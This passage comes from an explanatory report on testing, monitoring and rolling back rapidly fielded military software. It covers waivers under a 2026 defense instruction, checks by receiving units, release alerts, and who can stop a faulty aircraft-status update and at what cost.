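| Conditions for a continuous authority to operate | Department memo and criteria | Yes |
| Independent government cyber tests | 2026 instruction and department manuals | Probably, unless a law requires them for that program |
| Human approval of critical AI-written changes | 2026 instruction | Yes |
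| A security framework for AI and a team to assess AI models | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | No |

The 2026 instruction also lets services and agencies request exceptions through a department website, so a factory may have got one without going to the board. An assessor should ask for a written record of every waiver and exception, with its reason and expiry date.

A legal requirement can also weaken without a waiver. The law still requires DOT&E to oversee major programs, but it doesn't set how many people do this. Programs can also take a route that the law doesn't cover. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, to avoid some tests. According to the letter from Congress, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026.

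The public cases of rushed software, such as the three-week delivery of KRADOS and the Navy's Overmatch update, are better evidence that software was fielded early than that it caused harm. Schmidt and colleagues also cite a drone that couldn't link to a Navy ship and an AI guidance system that failed under jamming, problems discovered only after troops had received the equipment.

A commander may reasonably accept an imperfect tool when the alternative is worse, as during the evacuation from Kabul, but will make a better choice knowing which tests the factory left out. It makes sense to drop the slowest checks before the most useful ones. Comparing the old and new versions on yesterday's data might take an hour, while a complete set of documents might take weeks and can be finished afterwards. Any postponed test needs a date and somebody responsible for it, or it will probably never happen.

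### The receiving unit and monitoring in use

The unit that installs a release is often the last to examine it before it affects operations. The 2026 instruction calls for regular contact with representative users but doesn't give that unit a right to refuse a release. The unit has to get that right from its agreement with the factory or from its own authorizing official.

An air operations center could keep a file of, say, 50 aircraft reports with their correct translations and use it to test every new version before installation. The file should include late reports, missing reports and reports from an aircraft that can fly only some missions. Both faulty edits would then fail the test. The center's staff should write the file themselves, because a file from the factory might contain the factory's mistakes.

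For an important update, the center can run the new version alongside the old one for a day while planners use only the old one. Software then lists where the results differ. At the base with 20 aircraft, five would change from "limited" to "available", and a planner could ask why before anyone relied on the new figure. This comparison works best for calculations that both versions can run on the same data. Comparing versions is harder when people respond to what they see on the screen, because their decisions then depend on which version they are using.

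Once the new version is in use, tools watch for crashes, delays and signs of attack. The instruction requires US Cyber Command to specify the security data that systems and pipelines must supply, and requires factories to collect user feedback and usage data. This monitoring doesn't necessarily check whether the aircraft figures are true.

A factory can add an alert that compares the number of available aircraft before and after each release and calls a person if it changes by more than, for example, 10 percent. The translation fault raises the number from 12 to 17, about 42 percent, so the alert would catch it at once. The alert would also produce false alarms, because aircraft sometimes break down or return from repair in groups. The ordering fault could affect one aircraft at a time and stay below any sensible threshold. A daily comparison with the base's own list would be slower but more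 likely to find that fault.

### Stopping a release and restoring the old version

Several people can stop a faulty release, but they stop different things. The times in the table are estimates based on ordinary software practice and will vary by site.

| Who | What they can do | How fast | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the center | Pause the deployment tool and restore the previous version | Minutes, if the old version is on site and the operator has permission | Any improvements in the new version |
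| Factory's release manager | Stop further deployments and send out the old version | Minutes on a connected system, possibly days across a boundary | A pause for other sites |
| Watch officer at the cybersecurity service provider | Disconnect the system | Minutes | Planners lose the tool |
| Authorizing official | Withdraw permission to run the system | Probably hours or longer | The whole system stops |
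| Commander | Tell staff not to rely on the tool | As fast as the message travels | Planners go back to manual work |

Revoking a continuous authority to operate doesn't belong in the table, because it mainly restricts later releases.

The 2026 instruction requires software to have ways to roll back and recover, and requires factories to test them, but it sets no time limit. An assessor can ask for a demonstration at an actual center, preferably on a night shift when the factory's experts are off duty. The center should be able to restore the old version without help, since it may have no connection to the factory at the time.

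Restoring the old version of a program may not restore its data. If the new version stored aircraft status in a different form, the old version may be unable to read it. Wrong entries also stay in the database and in every application that copied them. The factory needs a backup from before the release and a record of which version produced each value, so staff can correct the wrong entries without losing the correct ones added since.

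Finding a fault in a release usually takes longer than rolling the release back. Suppose planners make 20 aircraft assignments an hour with a faulty version and somebody notices the fault after eight hours. If rollback takes another hour, they will have made 180 assignments before it finishes. Cutting the rollback to ten minutes reduces the total to about 163. Noticing the fault two hours earlier, with the one-hour rollback, reduces it to 140. A factory that advertises fast rollback should therefore also be able to show how quickly it detects faults.

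Those assignments may already be in the air tasking order. Planners send the order to squadrons, tanker crews and other headquarters, which build their own plans around it. When the center restores the old version of the software, its screens show the right number of aircraft again, but the order already sent to squadrons doesn't change. Somebody has to work out which missions used the bad data, tell each unit and find replacement aircraft. If an aircraft with a broken radar has already taken off, a controller has to reach the crew by radio.
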